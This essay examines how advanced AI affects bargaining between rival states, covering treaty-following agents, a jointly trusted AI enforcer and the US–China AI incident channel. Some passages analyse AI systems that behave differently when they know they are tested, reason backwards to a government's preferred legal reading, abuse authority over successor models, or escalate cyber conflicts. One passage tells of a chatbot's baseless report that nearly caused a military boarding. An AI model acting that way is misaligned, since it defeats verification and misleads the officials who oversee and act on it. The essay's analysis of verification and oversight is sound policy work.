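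Fearon gives two main reasons why countries fight anyway. One is private information, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of a country that makes a low offer because it doesn't know that its rival's army is strong. Suppose the first country would beat a weak army 80% of the time and a strong one 40% of the time. A weak second country would accept just over 1, while a strong one would fight if offered less than 5. On average, the first country gets more by making the low offer than by offering half the water, unless the chance that its rival's army is strong is above two-thirds. A strong country can't prevent the war just by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same claim.

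The other reason is that countries can't always commit to keeping a deal. Robert Powell, another political scientist, analysed how this happens when power shifts. Suppose the first country would win a war 70% of the time today but only 10% of the time next year, because the second is growing stronger. A war now would settle who gets the water in both years, so it is worth 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13 to the first country. If the first country keeps the peace, it can get at most 10 this year and 2 next year, because by then the second could get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting. That total of 12 is less than the 13 it expects from war, so it attacks now.

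Both countries would prefer a deal that gave the first 14 over the two years and the second 6, because the second would get only 5 from a war today. But the second country would have to accept 6 next year, when it could get 8 by fighting, and it can't commit now to keeping the deal then. It could have a controller run the gate next year, as the operators did, but its army could seize the controller too.

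Advanced AI could worsen both problems. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has and roughly how big a data centre is, but not which algorithms run inside it. A country far enough ahead in AI might also gain such a decisive advantage that nobody else could hold it to its earlier promises. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack first. Even in Gan's model of a pause, where neither side goes to war, the agreement fails once a secret advance could succeed too quickly.

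### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes building treaty commitments into the agents that governments deploy. Each agent would obey its government but refuse any act that would breach a particular treaty.

The proposal addresses the risk that an agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty whenever that seemed useful, even without an order, and that the government could then deny responsibility. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution or sanctions. An AI agent may have none of these restraints, so even a government that meant to comply would struggle to convince others that its agents would comply too.

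A treaty-following agent could check its own plans in the following way:

1. It looks for anything in its goal or its plan that the treaty might prohibit.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other applicable law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach, and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
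5. It goes ahead if the risk is low enough. Otherwise it refuses, and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

If a minister told such an agent to pump more than the quota, it would decline. Researching the law before every act would take a lot of work, so the article suggests agents could reuse earlier analyses or reserve the full check for doubtful cases.

This could help with Powell's problem. If the second country's pumps and army depended on treaty-following agents, those agents would still refuse next year to take more than its agreed 6. But the government could escape the commitment if its own soldiers and engineers could do the work, or if it could retrain the agents to remove the restriction. The article itself raises the retraining problem. Having today's models ensure that their successors obey the treaty might require giving them so much access and authority that few governments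 would agree, and a misaligned model could abuse it.

### Who interprets the text and who answers for the agent

Each agent interprets the treaty to control its own conduct, and its reading doesn't bind anyone else. By default, it would apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which give a term its ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under these rules, it would also consider later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law.

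Two agents can follow the same rules and still disagree. A government's lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that suits the government, and it would probably want its agents to do the same. Someone could also tamper with the evidence of how countries have applied the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* points to the Pravda network, which published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could protect their agents by letting them consult only an authenticated record.

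The parties can also write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal whose rulings are final. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced a real one. This seems the better choice, because it leaves the last decision to people and gives both sides' agents the same answer. But it also gives the tribunal a lot of power, and countries might withdraw if its rulings differed too much from what they had meant.

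An agent's written explanation may not show how it reached its conclusion. It might start with the conclusion its government wants and then find a legal argument for it. The article suggests that the parties could instead test the agents on many cases until both accept the answers, much as people assess a judge by the consistency of the rulings. But a capable agent might behave differently when it knows it is being tested, so good results wouldn't guarantee that it would decide real disputes the same way.

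If the agent breaches the treaty anyway, its government should be held responsible, though current law leaves some doubt about this. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, has written widely accepted articles on when a state is responsible for conduct, but its commentary says that an act of the state must involve some human action or omission. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that deploying and instructing an agent could be enough. The government also supplies the agent's computing power and can stop it at any moment, which supports treating the agent's acts as the government's own.

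The article rejects making the agents international legal persons, partly because this would separate them from the governments that are supposed to be making the commitment. A treaty clause making each party answerable for its agents is simpler. Without such a clause, an agent could also reason that the treaty doesn't bind it because it is neither a party to the treaty nor an organ of the state.

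### Agents outside the treaty

Like the operator that used a subsidiary to drill a second well, a government could give a forbidden task to another ministry's agents, a private company or a hidden data centre. The treaty can cover all agents in a country's territory and make the government responsible for them, but somebody still has to find the hidden agents and trace their acts.

A government could also divide a forbidden task among many agents. Each might conclude that its own part is lawful, even if it can see that the combined result is not. Checking the whole plan would prevent this, provided some agent or person can see all of it. Longer treaties can close other loopholes in advance, and agents can read far more text than diplomats can, but longer treaties also contain more provisions that might conflict.

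Each side then needs proof that the other is running treaty-following agents. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests checking that nobody has altered an approved model, measuring a data centre's energy use for signs of reasoning that the agent didn't write down, and having agents connect regularly to a certified server that randomly audits their legal judgments. Checking that a model is unchanged would probably reveal less than letting inspectors read its military instructions, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But this check wouldn't detect a second, unrestricted model in another building.

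### A jointly trusted enforcer

A much more ambitious proposal is for rivals to put their weapons, or at least the power to use them, under the control of an AI they both trust. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state will enforce them. Groups of states have sometimes created an authority above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government with its own military power. Rival powers have never had a global institution they trusted with that much force.

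Supporters argue that AI could fill this gap because it might follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. Such an enforcer would address both of Fearon's problems. Each country could show its military secrets to the enforcer but not to the other country, and the enforcer would find terms that both prefer to war. It could also hold the rising country to the agreement. In the two-year example, it would guarantee the first country's 4 units of next year's water, and the second country would no longer have an army free to take them.

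The countries' own AI systems, rather than people, could negotiate the detailed rules, train the enforcer together and hold its weights in joint custody. Leaders might find handing enforcement to an AI less strange than it sounds today, because by then they might already rely on AI to run much of their armed forces and economies. Even agents with completely opposed goals would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive fight, unless one of them values the other side's losses for their own sake and so sees some of the destruction as a benefit.

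One objection is that verifying the enforcer is as hard as verifying any other neural network, and that the countries would also have to check every tool they used to do it. Supporters reply that the arrangement only has to be better than the alternative, which is possible even if the enforcer might fail. Suppose it guarantees a split of 6 and 4 in the one-year example, where war is worth 5 and 3. If its failure would leave a country with nothing, the first country should accept a failure risk of up to one in six and the second up to one in four. But an enforcer that controls both countries' weapons could do far more damage than a war between them. If its failure would mean a loss of 100 for each country, a 1% risk is already too high.

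Rapid change is another difficulty because, in Powell's example, the larger the coming shift in power, the harder it is to compensate the country that is losing ground. Supporters may be right that higher stakes also give everyone more reason to negotiate, but the countries need an enforcer before the shift takes place, and a stronger motive doesn't make one faster to build or test.

A country close to a decisive lead may also prefer to wait. Suppose the first country expects that if its rival leaves it alone for a year, it will have a 90% chance of taking all the water. Waiting is then worth 9 to it. The second country can still get 3 by fighting now, so no split satisfies both. But the second country would threaten war while it still could. If the first believes the threat, its alternative to a deal is a war worth 5, and a settlement becomes possible again, although it may be lopsided.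 Peace would then depend on the second country being credibly willing to start a war. It would also have to learn how far ahead its rival is while it can still make that threat credibly, and AI capabilities are hard to observe from outside.

A permanent settlement would preserve the distribution of power on the day the parties made it. Countries with no bargaining power might get nothing, and leaders whose AI systems served them personally could divide the world at everybody else's expense. Supporters accept this danger but add that the parties could limit the settlement to weapons and leave culture and politics open if they valued that freedom. This wouldn't protect people whose rulers don't value it. An expiry date would bring back the commitment problem, because a country that expected to be stronger by that date could wait for it.

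Better tools might improve verification, but a more basic objection is that a perfectly reliable enforcer would make an unjust settlement harder to undo. Supporters expect small agreements to lead to larger ones, perhaps quickly, so it is important to decide early which powers the enforcer should never have.

### Refusing and punishing

The two proposals carry very different risks of escalation. A treaty-following agent judges only its own next act. If it wrongly decides that a lawful act is a breach, its government loses the benefit of that act, but the other side has suffered no harm that it must avenge. An enforcer has to decide whether another party broke the agreement and, if so, act against that party.

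Suppose an enforcer checks each of two countries every day, catches 99% of breaches and raises a false alarm in one check per thousand. If each country commits a breach once every ten years, the enforcer will detect about 0.2 real breaches a year and raise about 0.73 false alarms, so almost four in five alarms will be false. The enforcer would need several independent sources of evidence before using force, and a way to repair the damage if it was wrong. A joint enforcer does remove the danger of military retaliation, because the country it punishes no longer has an army.

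Treaty-following agents can also be drawn into retaliation. International law sometimes allows a country to suspend its own obligations in response to another's breach. An agent that knew this might conclude that the other side had cheated and stop complying too, even though faulty gauges or conflicting logs could have misled it. The treaty could prevent this by requiring agents to keep complying until the tribunal, or a designated person, has confirmed the breach.

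AI agents can escalate a conflict even when there is no agreement to break. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva imagine two countries that use AI agents for cyber operations. One country's attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, while the other's defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Each then gives the other a reason to become more aggressive, until the attacks have consequences beyond the computer systems. Unlike Jervis's spiral model, this escalation doesn't require either side to misjudge the other's intentions.

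The scenario is hypothetical, but the essay cites the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent. Escalating interactions between high-speed trading programs contributed to a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion.

AI companies already use monitoring systems that call in a person when an agent crosses certain thresholds. SIPRI's essay warns that companies mostly test their own agents in isolation, which can miss dangers that arise only when different companies' agents interact. It recommends neutral environments for testing these agents together, along with shared norms of behaviour. One useful norm for the two cyber agents would be a ban on entering the other country's networks in self-defence. A treaty-following agent could apply that rule without working out who had started the exchange.

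### Hotlines and the US–China incident channel

A person who rereads the evidence can also stop a false alarm. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry claimed not to know about it. If the account is accurate, a program that acted on the first report would have gone ahead with the boarding.

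A hotline lets the other side supply information that might prevent such a mistake. American and Chinese negotiators discussed one for AI in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, either country could use it to warn of a rogue AI system or to explain that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack. Later that month both governments announced that they had agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. (The White House calls AI "super intelligence".)

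EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described the channel as still only a plan after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about it on 10 November. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue. As of 5 December, neither government seems to have announced any result, and there is no public sign that the channel is working. The two presidents may discuss it again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, where The Straits Times expects them to meet (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

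The governments also have to agree on what to report. Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, with China resisting any threshold that one side could set alone. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them.

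Even a well-run hotline works at human speed. The flash crash was over in 15 minutes, and officials might need longer than that to find out whose agent was responsible. The countries could instruct their agents to fall back to passive defence as soon as either side sends an alert, and to stay there while people investigate. That would give officials time to use the hotline, although an attacker could send a false alert to weaken its target's response.

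Trump and Xi also seem to have agreed on a broader safeguard when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult because a strike an officer approved looks the same from outside as one a program launched alone. The officer's approval may also mean little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organization, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

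The US and Chinese militaries already have other communication channels. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their maritime safety group and their crisis communication group both met in November. But governments can close these channels when relations worsen. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that the maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024. An AI channel that closed for the same reason would be unavailable when a false alarm was most dangerous. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.
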